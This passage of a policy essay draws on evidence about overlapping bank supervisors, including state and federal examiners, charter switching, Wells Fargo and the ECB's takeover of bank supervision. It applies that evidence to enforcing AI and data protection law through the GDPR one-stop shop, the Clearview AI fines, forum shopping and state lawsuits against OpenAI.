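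Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. The federal share was 69% for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so the average bank's rating fell when federal examiners came and partly recovered when state examiners returned. The gap was widest for the management score, which leaves examiners the most room for judgement.

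Banks also held more capital, recorded more bad loans and reported lower profits after a federal examination, but they did not lend less. Some started adjusting their books in the six months before federal examiners were due, which probably hid part of the difference between the two teams of examiners.

Leniency may have done harm. More banks failed in the states where the gap between federal and state ratings was widest, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets there at bigger discounts. For an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher chance of later falling to a rating of 4 or 5. These are correlations, and states with lenient examiners may have differed in other ways. The published version of Agarwal and colleagues' *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) says only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective, whereas the draft stated this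 as a finding.

Local unemployment best explained why state examiners were more lenient. When it rose by one standard deviation, the gap between state and federal ratings widened by about half, which suggests that state examiners were more lenient when local jobs were at risk. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, rated banks more like the federal agencies did, but having more examiners per bank made no difference. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs in banking. Fewer examiners moved to the financial industry in the lenient states.

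The 1994 law also changed how the two authorities shared the work. Before it, federal and state examiners had both examined a bank in every cycle. Once they began to alternate, banks got better ratings than similar national banks and thrifts, reported fewer bad loans, and held slightly less equity. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that supervision had become more lenient because a bank now met its tougher examiner only half as often. (They assumed that the stricter view had prevailed when both examined a bank together.)

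So the two authorities were stricter when they overlapped fully than when they took turns. Lawmakers who want to spare companies a duplicate inspection should consider which inspection they are removing. Researchers still rely on the rotation. *Supervising Failing banks* (2026) uses it to study the start of the 2008 financial crisis, again treating state examiners as more lenient.

### Do banks gain by changing supervisor?

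Banks can also change supervisors permanently by changing their charter or their membership of the Federal Reserve System. Between 1977 and 2003 they changed their main federal supervisor 2,298 times, and 10.8% of banks did so at least once. Rosen examined whether this freedom led to useful competition between supervisors or to a "race for the bottom". If supervisors attract banks by tolerating risk, banks that switch should fail more often. If supervisors attract banks by being flexible or specialised, the profits of banks that switch should rise without extra failures. He excluded switches that followed mergers, a third of the total, because two merging banks with different supervisors have to pick one.

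Switching regulators made little difference before 1992. After that, a bank's return on assets rose by about 0.21 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the average return, in the five years after a switch, relative to similar banks that didn't switch. Over the whole period, 1.46% of switchers failed within five years, compared with the 1.82% expected from their finances at the time of the switch. Rosen took this as evidence of useful competition among regulators.

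Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that banks that switched charters were more likely to have a better rating at the next examination. Among national banks rated 3, about two thirds of those that moved to a state charter had a better rating, compared with about a third of those that kept their charter. Among state banks, the shares were half of those that switched and a third of those that didn't. The banks that switched may have been healthier, however, because supervisors are supposed to turn away troubled applicants.

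Rezende dealt with this by using differences in fees. States and the OCC charge according to a bank's size, and their scales have kinks and jumps, so two banks of almost the same size can face quite different fees. That gives some banks a reason to switch that is unrelated to their health. Estimated this way, switching in either direction raised a bank's chance of a sound rating (1 or 2) to almost 100%, compared with 87% or 88% for banks that stayed. Because this happened in both directions, it cannot be explained by one agency being more lenient than the other, and each seems to have rated newcomers generously.

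The exact figure is less reliable than the direction of the effect. Rezende had only the states' 2013 fee scales, which he applied to two decades, and he studied only banks with assets between $20 million and $500 million.

Rezende also found that switchers failed more often than other banks with the same rating. Rosen's result seems to conflict with this, but he made a different comparison. He tested whether switchers failed more often than their own earlier finances predicted, using data that ended before the 2008 crisis. Rezende tested whether a good rating meant as much for a bank that had just switched, using data that ran to 2012. Both could be right if most banks switch for ordinary reasons and a weak minority switch to delay bad news.

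Colonial Bank seems to belong to that minority. It had already changed supervisor in 1997 and 2003. In 2008, while the OCC was trying to lower its rating, Colonial moved to a state charter, and the OCC believed that its findings had prompted the move. Colonial failed in 2009. A lenient rating may not be deliberate, though. When Vineyard Bank moved to the OCC in 2006, the agency rated it 2, and an OCC official later said that examiners hadn't known about steps its previous supervisors had taken in response to problems there. Vineyard also failed in 2009.

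Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main reform after the financial crisis. Section 612 generally bars a bank from changing its charter while it is under a formal enforcement order or a written agreement with its supervisor over a significant matter, according to the *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks*. A bank that expects an order or agreement can still try to switch before either is in place.

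### Countrywide, Washington Mutual and the end of the thrift office

Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, made the best-known switch. In March 2007 it gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision. The OCC had been looking harder at its property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve had criticised a type of mortgage that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, give these as the reasons for the move. Baker's *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping* also attributes it to a wish for less scrutiny. Countrywide had a legitimate reason to switch as well, since a thrift charter suited a company whose main business was home loans.

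The thrift office had all the power it needed to deal with Countrywide's lending. The enforcement gap arose because the company had been able to choose the regulator it expected to use that power least. Countrywide was close to collapse by January 2008, when Bank of America agreed to buy it. Changing its charter had not freed it from state attorneys general, and later that year a group of them, led by those of California and Illinois, obtained a settlement with about $8.4 billion in relief for its borrowers, though only after the loans had gone bad.

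Washington Mutual, a thrift with $188 billion in insured deposits, was supervised mainly by the federal Office of Thrift Supervision, but the FDIC could also step in because it insured the deposits. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee described how the thrift office repeatedly found serious problems with the bank's lending and risk management from 2004 to 2008. The bank promised to fix them and didn't. The thrift office took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions, and at times it obstructed the FDIC's examiners. The subcommittee also found that Washington Mutual paid 12 to 15% of the thrift office's fee income.

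Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in US history. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had an interest in acting because it would have had to pay insured depositors, but the bank's primary regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, controlled its access to the bank.

The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the thrift office, a lenient supervisor, and in July 2011 most of its thrifts moved to the OCC. In *The Death of a Regulator* (2017), João Granja and Christian Leuz found that supervision of these thrifts became stricter and that the thrifts increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%. The increase came mostly from thrifts that were already well capitalized, which suggests that tougher examiners pushed managers to run their lending better. More businesses opened, and more closed, in the counties where the thrifts had a large presence. These results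 count against the assumption that strict supervision must reduce useful activity, though a rise in one kind of loan does not show that it has no drawbacks.

### What happened when federal law displaced state law

Congress and the courts are now arguing over whether federal AI law should override state law. Mortgage lending went through a similar change in January 2004, when the OCC exempted national banks from most state laws against predatory lending. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar, compares national banks in states that had such laws with those in states that had none, where the exemption changed nothing.

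After the exemption, national banks in the states with these laws made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for repaying early. In counties where national banks had a large market share, lenders still bound by the state laws responded to the new competition by making more use of risky terms that those laws did not cover.

The OCC's exemption removed specific bans without replacing them with equally strict federal ones, so it is a warning mainly against a federal AI law that overrides state laws and leaves federal enforcement weak.

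### Wells Fargo's sham accounts

For years, Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for to meet sales targets. The bank had several federal supervisors, including the OCC, the Federal Reserve and, from 2011, the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In April 2017, the OCC published a review of its own role, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo*. Its examiners had known since January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's incentive scheme. They raised the complaints with the executive in charge, but the reviewers found no record that the examiners had investigated the cause or made the bank do so.

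The pressure on Wells Fargo came from outside bank supervision. The *Los Angeles Times* described the bank's sales culture in December 2013, and the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in May 2015. The city, the CFPB and the OCC announced penalties on the same day in September 2016. The table includes the later payments.

| Date | Authority | Payment | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | CFPB | $100 million | Sham accounts |
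| September 2016 | OCC | $35 million | Sham accounts |
| September 2016 | Los Angeles | $50 million | Sham accounts |
| April 2018 | CFPB and OCC | $1 billion in total | Car insurance and mortgage charges |
| December 2018 | All 50 states and the District of Columbia | $575 million | Sham accounts, car insurance and other practices |
| February 2020 | Justice Department and securities regulator | $3 billion | Sham accounts |

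The Wells Fargo case supports both sides of the argument over overlapping regulators. A single national supervisor would have been the OCC, which had the complaints in 2010 and did not act on them. A city with no role in supervising banks forced action using California's unfair competition law, the statute that the state's attorney general relies on against OpenAI and that city attorneys in California's largest cities can also enforce. However, having many supervisors did not prevent several years of inaction.

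The first three authorities to penalize the bank coordinated, and together they collected $185 million for about two million accounts. In 2018 the CFPB credited the OCC's $500 million penalty against its own $1 billion penalty. But the December 2018 and February 2020 settlements dealt with the sham accounts again, and the bank had no double jeopardy argument against them because of *Hudson* and dual sovereignty.

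Whether the later payments were excessive depends on whether the first was large enough. The bank earned more than $20 billion a year and could easily absorb the first payment of $185 million. If American law had barred a second penalty for the same facts, that payment would have ended the matter before the authorities knew its full extent. In 2017 the bank raised its estimate of the number of accounts involved to as many as 3.5 million.

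### Official reviews of the structure

Seven months before the Wells Fargo penalties, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the whole system in *Financial Regulation* (February 2016). It concluded that fragmentation and overlap had made supervision inefficient, led agencies to treat similar institutions inconsistently, and left some consumers less protected than others. The GAO accepted that involving several agencies can have benefits in a complex field. It asked Congress to consider changing the structure, but Congress did not.

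The GAO and the rating studies both found inconsistency among supervisors. Another danger is that all of a bank's supervisors act too slowly, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The bank had a California charter, so both the state and the Federal Reserve supervised it, and they were largely consistent with each other. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. California acknowledged in its own review that regulators had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

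A second regulator is a weak backup when it works much like the first. The two supervisors saw much the same information, used the same rating scale, and tended to respond to an ignored warning by issuing another. Los Angeles was more useful in the Wells Fargo case partly because it worked so differently from a bank supervisor.

### Moving euro-area banks to the European Central Bank

Europe, by contrast, centralized much of its bank supervision in November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) began directly supervising about 120 of the largest banking groups in the euro area. These groups held more than 80% of the area's banking assets. National supervisors kept responsibility for the smaller banks, and their staff also serve on the teams that examine the large ones.

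*Supranational Supervision* (2022), by Rainer Haselmann, Sanket Singla and Vikrant Vig, compares the two groups using cases in which banks under different supervisors had lent to the same firm, so the risk was the same. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against such a loan than banks under the local supervisor. Local supervisors had also been more lenient with larger banks, and the ECB ended that advantage.

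Central supervision also had drawbacks. The banks' risk models became less informative, which suggests some local knowledge was lost. Especially risky loans moved to the smaller banks that the ECB did not supervise directly, and firms that depended on the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales, employment and investment.

In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (2020), Carlo Altavilla, Miguel Boucinha, José-Luis Peydró and Frank Smets used loan records from 15 European countries and found that central supervision reduced lending to the riskiest firms and increased it to firms without overdue loans. Granja and Leuz similarly found that stricter supervision of the American thrifts changed which loans banks made as well as how many.

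Neither study can fully separate the effect of the new supervisor from everything else that changed. Before taking over, the ECB carried out a one-off review of the large banks' books, and that alone may have made banks more careful. Still, as in the United States, the more local supervisor was more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues had drawn this lesson for Europe in 2013, advising lawmakers to include triggers that let a more distant supervisor step in, especially in bad times and at larger banks.

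### The American structure in 2026

The United States has not merged any of its federal bank supervisors since it closed the thrift office. In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that advisers to President-elect Donald Trump were asking whether he could abolish the FDIC, but the agency survives. According to Heltman's *Bank prudential regulators House testimony* (2026), its head was due to appear before a House committee in June 2026 with the heads of the OCC and the credit union regulator and the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In December PYMNTS's *Banks Ask the Fed to Let Them Share a Stablecoin Issuer* (2026) still counted three federal banking regulators.

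The changes have come inside the agencies. The Federal Reserve finished reorganising its bank oversight unit in June (PYMNTS, *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks*, 2026). In October it announced plans to divide supervision into five regions, each under one leader, and to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026). In *The oversight gap*, Ryan (2026) worried that all three agencies were shrinking while more financial technology companies were obtaining charters.

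A rule the FDIC proposed in September would also affect how much the supervisors differ. It would let state-chartered banks share some of the national banks' exemption from state law when they operate outside their home state (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks*). If the FDIC adopts it, banks will have one less reason to switch charters, and states will lose some control over banks chartered in other states.

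Campbell (2026), in *What comes next for the Fed's regulatory independence?*, reported that the Supreme Court seems to have let the Federal Reserve decide its own approach to bank oversight for now, but that discrepancies between two recent rulings invite further challenges. If one administration could direct all three federal bank regulators, they would remain legally separate but be more likely to loosen supervision at the same time.

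### How far does the comparison hold for AI?

A bank needs a licence to open, and examiners then inspect it on a schedule and see its confidential records. Many banks pay their supervisor. None of this applies to most AI companies. The nearest American equivalent, the June 2026 framework for early government access to models, is officially voluntary. In Europe, no law requires the AI Office to examine every developer each year.

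The OCC had the Wells Fargo complaints on file, and the thrift office knew for years about Washington Mutual's loans, but neither used the information. An AI regulator is more likely not to have it at all. Authorities seem to have learned late, if at all, about most of the losses of control that California alleges against OpenAI. Routine examination would address that problem, but the banking record suggests that the next problem would be getting examiners to act on what they find.

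The finding most applicable to AI is that identical rules do not produce identical enforcement. Federal and state examiners used the same rating scale and, for most of the period, had written agreements on how to divide the work, yet one group downgraded banks far more often than the other. Common definitions and forms would make overlapping AI rules cheaper to follow, as Kalmenovitz and colleagues' work on fragmentation suggests, but they are unlikely to make 27 national authorities equally strict.

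State bank examiners were lenient because they were protecting local banks and jobs. An AI authority has a similar motive to hold back when a developer employs thousands of people in its country or state. But most of the state attorneys general who have sued OpenAI come from states where it employs few people, so they lose little if it has to slow down. Local interest could make them harsher than a national regulator would be. California is the exception, because it sued even though OpenAI is based there.

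For anyone setting up an AI regulator, the most useful finding is probably that training and experience brought state examiners closer to the federal ones, while extra examiners did not. Few people have the skill to examine frontier models, so 27 thinly staffed authorities might well do worse than one good team.

The European results also support centralising supervision of large AI models. The main drawback of moving bank supervision to the ECB was the loss of local knowledge, but a national authority in Portugal, for example, has no special knowledge of a model that a company trained in California. Supervising such models centrally, through the AI Office, therefore loses little. National authorities may know a local hospital or bank well, however, and the amended AI Act mostly leaves them to supervise how such institutions use AI. The ECB's experience also suggests that risky activity can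 move to whatever the central supervisor does not cover, which for AI might be smaller developers or companies that adapt models with freely downloadable weights.

Supervision of Washington Mutual and Vineyard Bank failed partly because regulators did not share access or information, and the AI Act's limits on passing evidence between cases could have a similar effect. A second authority that cannot see the first one's file may, like the FDIC at Washington Mutual, have the power to act but too little evidence to use it in time.

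The results on charter switching apply poorly to AI. An AI company has no charter to exchange, and it can't escape Arizona's consumer law by moving its headquarters while it still sells to people in Arizona. Rezende's finding that supervisors treat newcomers generously depends on supervisors gaining fees and influence when a company arrives, but public budgets fund most AI enforcers. The Commission charges very large platforms a supervision fee under the Digital Services Act, but a platform can't take that fee to another supervisor, so the Commission has no reason to be lenient to keep it.

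The estimates of the harm from lenient supervision don't transfer to AI either. Researchers could link lenient ratings to bank failures because thousands of banks were rated over decades and hundreds of them failed. There are only a few frontier AI developers, no authority rates them on a common scale, and the worst outcomes have not happened.

Outside assessors hired under the FRONTIER Act could still become dependent on fees. An assessor that criticised a developer too freely might lose that client to a more lenient competitor, much as the thrift office could have lost Washington Mutual. Lawmakers could avoid this by having a public body assign the assessors and rotate them on a fixed schedule. Rotation would also let researchers compare how strictly different assessors judged the same developer, as Agarwal and colleagues did with bank examiners.

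## Can companies choose their regulator, or regulators their court?

AI companies cannot change regulators by switching charters, as banks can, but they can influence which authority deals with them, and authorities can influence which court hears their cases. The term "forum shopping" covers three practices with different effects. A company may establish itself in a country where it expects mild enforcement. It may seek a quick, lenient final decision from one authority to block a heavier penalty from another. Or an authority or claimant may choose the law or court that best suits its case.

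### How the one-stop shop works

Under the GDPR, a company's main EU establishment determines its lead authority. This is normally its central administration in the EU, but an office with no real say over how the company uses personal data does not count. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, took this view in 2024, so a nameplate in Dublin is not enough. A cross-border case then goes through these steps:

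1. Someone complains to a national authority, usually their own, which passes the case to the lead authority. The lead authority can also open a case itself.
2. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those whose residents are affected.
3. Those authorities have four weeks to object, for instance to the findings or to the size of the fine.
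4. The lead authority either revises its draft or refers the dispute to the EDPB.
5. The EDPB settles the dispute by vote, and its decision binds the lead authority.
6. The lead authority issues the final decision, which the company can challenge in that country's courts.

The company gets one decision and one set of penalties for the whole EU, so there is little question of 27 authorities each fining it, though everyone else has to wait for the lead authority. In an emergency, another authority can act alone, but only on its own territory and for at most three months.

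### Was Ireland lenient?

Google, Meta, TikTok, X and OpenAI all have their main EU establishment in Ireland. Fine totals suggest that the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), has not gone easy on them, despite long-standing criticism that it does. The DPC had imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) counted about €6.11 billion for all of Europe. At that point, the DPC had imposed nine of the ten largest GDPR fines.

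These totals are weak evidence, because whichever authority supervised the largest companies would probably impose the largest fines. It is more useful to compare what Ireland proposed with what the other authorities made it do. In December 2020 the DPC proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. After the EDPB intervened in 2021, the fine was €225 million. In its draft decision on Facebook and Instagram, the DPC accepted Meta's legal basis for personalised advertising. The EDPB rejected it, and the fines came to €390 million. In 2022 the DPC proposed stopping Meta from sending Europeans' data to the United States, without fining it. The EDPB insisted on a fine, which was set at a record €1.2 billion in 2023. These three cases account for about 45% of Ireland's €4.04 billion.

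The EDPB had also told the DPC to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data. The DPC sued, arguing that the EDPB had no power to do this, and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025. The DPC may have sued more to defend its independence than to protect Meta, but going to court over an instruction to investigate invites suspicion that it was shielding the company.

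There has been less conflict recently. Other authorities agreed by consensus to the €530 million fine that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) imposed on TikTok in April 2025 for transferring data to China. The DPC may have learned from their earlier pressure what they would accept. If so, the objection procedure has some effect even when no one uses it.

Delay is a more persistent complaint. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data between May 2018 and February 2020, Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*. The case went back to complaints made in 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Forty American attorneys general had settled with Google over location tracking nearly four years earlier, in November 2022, for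 a similar sum of $391.5 million. Privacy Laws & Business' *News in Brief* called that deal the largest of its kind.

Regulators outside Ireland can be slow too. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts by automated decision, in a case that began with a complaint to the French regulator in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Ireland has issued only one larger fine, its record fine against Meta. Courts can also overturn large fines, as a Luxembourg court did in March 2026 when it set aside a €746 million fine on Amazon and sent the case back to the regulator.

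The DPC is also small for its job. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million, about 7% of the Google fine. That year it received 16,160 new cases and 1,015 requests for help from other European regulators.

By September 2026 Ireland had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies usually appeal. Google appealed in November, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). In June 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect, the High Court agreed in LinkedIn's appeal to decide first what kind of appeal a fined company can bring. While the appeals are pending, these fines also cannot support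 a double jeopardy defence.

None of this proves that companies chose Ireland for its regulator. Google and Facebook set up their European headquarters in Dublin years before the one-stop shop existed, and low corporate tax is enough to explain that choice. Moves made during an investigation are stronger evidence. TikTok established itself in Ireland while the Dutch authority was investigating it, so the Dutch could fine it only €750,000, for a breach that had already ended. The move did not spare TikTok large fines, as Ireland later fined it €345 million and then €530 million. OpenAI also opened its European headquarters in Dublin while Italy was investigating ChatGPT. When the Italian authority finished in December 2024, it sent the file to the DPC, which now leads on any breaches that continued after the move.

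### New deadlines from 2027

EU lawmakers responded to the delays with *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518*, which sets procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases. It applies from 2 April 2027, according to MLex's *Rules to speed up cross-border enforcement of EU's GDPR data law* (2025).

In a complex case, the lead authority will have to send the other authorities an early summary of the key issues, so that they can object before it spends years investigating the wrong question. It will have 12 months to produce a draft decision under a simplified procedure, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. In complex cases it will have 15 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. If a 27-month limit had applied to the Google inquiry, the draft would have been due in 2022.

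AI cases will rarely qualify for the simplified procedure. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) exclude, in principle, cases that affect many people in several countries, raise general legal questions, or involve the overlap between data protection and other fields of law. A case about training a chatbot on personal data could fall under all three exclusions.

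A decision remains valid even if the lead authority misses its deadlines, because lawmakers did not want companies to escape on a technicality. However, if the lead authority extends its deadline, other authorities can warn that people's rights need urgent protection. If it then misses the extended deadline, the law presumes that the need is urgent, and the other authorities can take temporary measures in their own countries.

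The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deadlines and a new duty to issue a decision in every case, but argued in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* that the text falls short of what is needed. The regulation also doesn't address the stage after the decision, where most of the money from Irish fines is held up.

### Clearview AI's parallel fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. It has no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so each national authority can act alone. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* describes how campaign groups took advantage of this in May 2021 by filing coordinated complaints with five authorities. The Italian, Greek, French and British authorities fined the company, and the Austrian one found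 its conduct illegal but did not fine it. The Dutch authority also fined it in 2024.

| Authority | Year | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid in 2025; regulator sought American help to serve the decision |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Under appeal |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Consulate in New York could not serve the decision |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for ignoring the order | Unpaid in 2025 |
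| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid in 2025; regulator examined whether directors were personally liable |

The four EU countries fined Clearview almost €96 million in total. By April 2025 the company had paid none of it, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia. Clearview has no known assets in the EU to seize, and no treaty requires American courts to collect European administrative fines. The GDPR requires such a company to appoint a representative in the EU, but Clearview never did. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had imposed its maximum fine to "name and shame" and did not expect payment.

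Clearview has defended itself only in Britain. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the British regulator had no jurisdiction over the company, but a higher tribunal partly allowed the regulator's appeal in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

Ne bis in idem did not stop the other fines, mainly because nobody asked a court to apply it. The Austrian campaign group noyb reports that Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions. Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it, and arguing that Italy had already punished it would have been hard to reconcile with that position.

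Clearview's chances in court would have been mixed. Each authority was protecting people in its own territory, so a court following *Nordzucker* could find that the facts differed. The Greek and Italian authorities had trouble serving their decisions, so the appeal period may never have started and the decisions may not be final. The British fine came after the United Kingdom had left the EU, so it would not block proceedings in the EU.

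Clearview built one database by one method, without regard to nationality. Its former chief executive said that nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is French. If nobody can separate the French part of the database from the Greek part, the facts look much more like a single act. The French and Greek authorities were also enforcing the same law for the same purpose, so a second penalty would not be justified under *Nordzucker*. Clearview may have had one of the better double jeopardy defences in European AI enforcement, but it never used it.

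Clearview had no EU establishment, so it received four fines instead of one decision from one regulator. The fines have not cost it anything so far, whereas it might have had to obey the single decision. This creates a perverse incentive to avoid having an EU establishment, but only for companies that can do without European customers and offices, which OpenAI and Google cannot.

### Could this happen under the AI Act?

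The AI Act has no one-stop shop for the systems that national authorities supervise. Each authority can act against a system on its own market, wherever the provider has its offices. A company gains less by moving to a country with a weak authority than it would under the GDPR, because authorities in other countries do not have to wait for that authority to act.

Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, and they can choose the country. The representative keeps documents and answers questions, but its location does not put that country's authority in sole charge. Where the Act requires outside certification, providers also choose the private body that certifies their system. That choice looks more like charter switching, because these bodies depend on fees from the companies they assess.

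The Act coordinates restrictions better than fines. An authority that restricts a dangerous system must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified and the others must follow it. One strict authority can therefore get a system restricted in every member state, whereas under the one-stop shop one slow authority can delay enforcement for everyone. No similar procedure applies to fines, so several authorities could each fine the same provider for harm on their own territories, as they did with Clearview.

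Differences in resources will affect which authorities enforce the law. According to Financier Worldwide, some data protection authorities combine investigations, formal decisions and guidance, while others act selectively and often only after a complaint. AI Act authorities will probably differ at least as much, since many countries were late even in naming theirs. A company that follows the law only where it expects enforcement would have to watch a handful of active countries.

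The AI Office's exclusive competence leaves the largest developers little room to choose their AI Act enforcer. If OpenAI moved its European headquarters from Dublin to Paris, it would change its lead data protection authority but not its AI Act enforcer. The amended Act does create a different choice, because a company's enforcer can depend on whether it builds its own model or licenses someone else's. Few companies would make such an expensive decision for this reason, but an undecided company might take it into account.

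The Clearview case could happen again under the AI Act. The Act bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Clearview's software is not a general-purpose model, so national authorities would enforce the ban, and each could fine the company. But the Act covers a foreign provider only if it supplies the EU market or people use its system's output in the EU, and Clearview says it has no customers there. The requirement to appoint a representative would not help much, since the company ignored the same requirement in the GDPR.

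### Settling early to block a heavier penalty

Even a lenient final decision can block a second one. In *Gözütok and Brügge* (2003), police had found illegal drugs at a man's coffee shop in the Dutch town of Heerlen. Dutch prosecutors dropped the case after he paid 3,750 guilders. A German court then gave him a suspended sentence of 17 months for conduct linked to the same drugs. The Court of Justice held that the Dutch settlement ruled out a German prosecution for the same acts, even though no judge had been involved in it.

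The *Volkswagen* ruling gives companies more reason to seek out a lenient regulator, because a later decision that becomes final first can defeat an earlier fine still under appeal. In principle, a company facing a €50 million fine in one country could keep appealing, settle with another country's authority for €2 million over the same facts, and then ask the first country's courts to annul the larger fine.

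Several rules make it harder for a company to avoid a second penalty by settling first with the authority it prefers. In *Kossowski* (2016), a Polish prosecutor had closed a robbery case without interviewing the victim or a key witness, both of whom lived in Germany. The Court of Justice held that this did not stop Germany from prosecuting, because Poland had not carried out a detailed investigation. A hurried decision based on little evidence would face the same objection. The settling authority must also have power over the facts in question, and a national consumer authority normally deals only with consumers in its own country. Where the two authorities enforce different laws, the second fine may be lawful anyway under *bpost*.

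AI companies have little room to choose their regulator. The GDPR already produces one decision for the whole EU, the AI Office alone enforces the AI Act against the largest developers, and commitments that a company offers the Office probably don't count as a final decision on the merits. Settling with one authority to block cases by others would work best where authorities in several countries enforce the same rule and the one that settles can deal with the conduct everywhere, which mostly means criminal prosecutors.

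There is little evidence that companies act on this logic. Volkswagen would not have accepted a €1 billion fine in Germany to escape a €5 million one in Italy. It had good reasons to end the German case quickly, and its double jeopardy argument in Italy looks like a by-product. bpost obtained its final decision by winning an appeal, not by settling. Airbus, which faced bribery investigations in France, Britain and the United States, dealt with the risk of repeated penalties by negotiating with all three countries at once. It settled with them on the same day in January 2020 for a total of about €3.6 billion.

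In Ireland, by contrast, fined companies have mostly chosen long appeals over early finality, partly because delaying payment saves them money. At an interest rate of 5%, Google gains about €20 million for each year it delays paying €403 million, unless a court adds interest. Finality is worth more than delay only if another authority is about to impose a larger fine for the same facts, and few companies have faced that.

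This evidence is limited because a company that settled for this reason would not announce it. A small fine in a decision that describes the facts unusually broadly would be a sign, especially if the company had asked for that wording. Settlement negotiations are confidential, so outsiders would seldom know whether it had.

### Authorities and claimants that choose

Authorities can choose too, often by relying on a different law. In September 2025 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €325 million over cookies and over advertisements placed between users' emails. Google's lead authority is Irish, but the CNIL relied on French rules about cookies and electronic marketing, which come from a separate EU directive with no one-stop shop. The EDPB's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* therefore lists the fine as a "national case". Where the AI Office has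 sole charge of a chatbot under the AI Act, another authority could similarly look for a breach of consumer law.

Claimants also choose where to bring their cases. After fines against Clearview failed, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. Austrian law makes some data protection breaches a crime, so prosecutors could pursue the company's managers personally, and the managers could then risk arrest if they travelled to Europe.

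The eight American states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 coordinated their filings but sued separately so that each could put its case to a local jury, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. Newsroom America reports that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta over children's safety. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta later agreed to an $18 billion settlement. Eight states have less bargaining power than 42, but each keeps control of its own case.

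American procedure makes a state's choice to sue in its own courts hard to undo. A company sued under state law can often move the case to federal court if the two sides are citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen for this purpose, so the rule does not cover suits by a state. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), screen makers accused of price fixing argued that a state suing on behalf of its residents was bringing a mass action, which can be moved to federal court. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. When several states sue in their own courts, no judge can combine the cases for pretrial work, as federal judges can with similar federal cases.

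Separate suits also make it more likely that at least one state will win. If eight states each had a 30% chance and the cases were independent, the chance of at least one win would be about 94%. The true figure is lower because the states rely largely on the same chat logs and whistleblower accounts. If Kansas loses, Montana can still go to trial, because it was not a party. If Kansas wins, some courts may let other states rely on its findings against OpenAI without proving them again. OpenAI has to win every case, which gives it a strong reason to settle.

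Congress has encouraged this kind of choice in competition law. A 2022 law bars federal courts from moving a state's federal antitrust suit to another district to combine it with similar cases. Texas used the law to bring its case over Google's advertising business back from New York.

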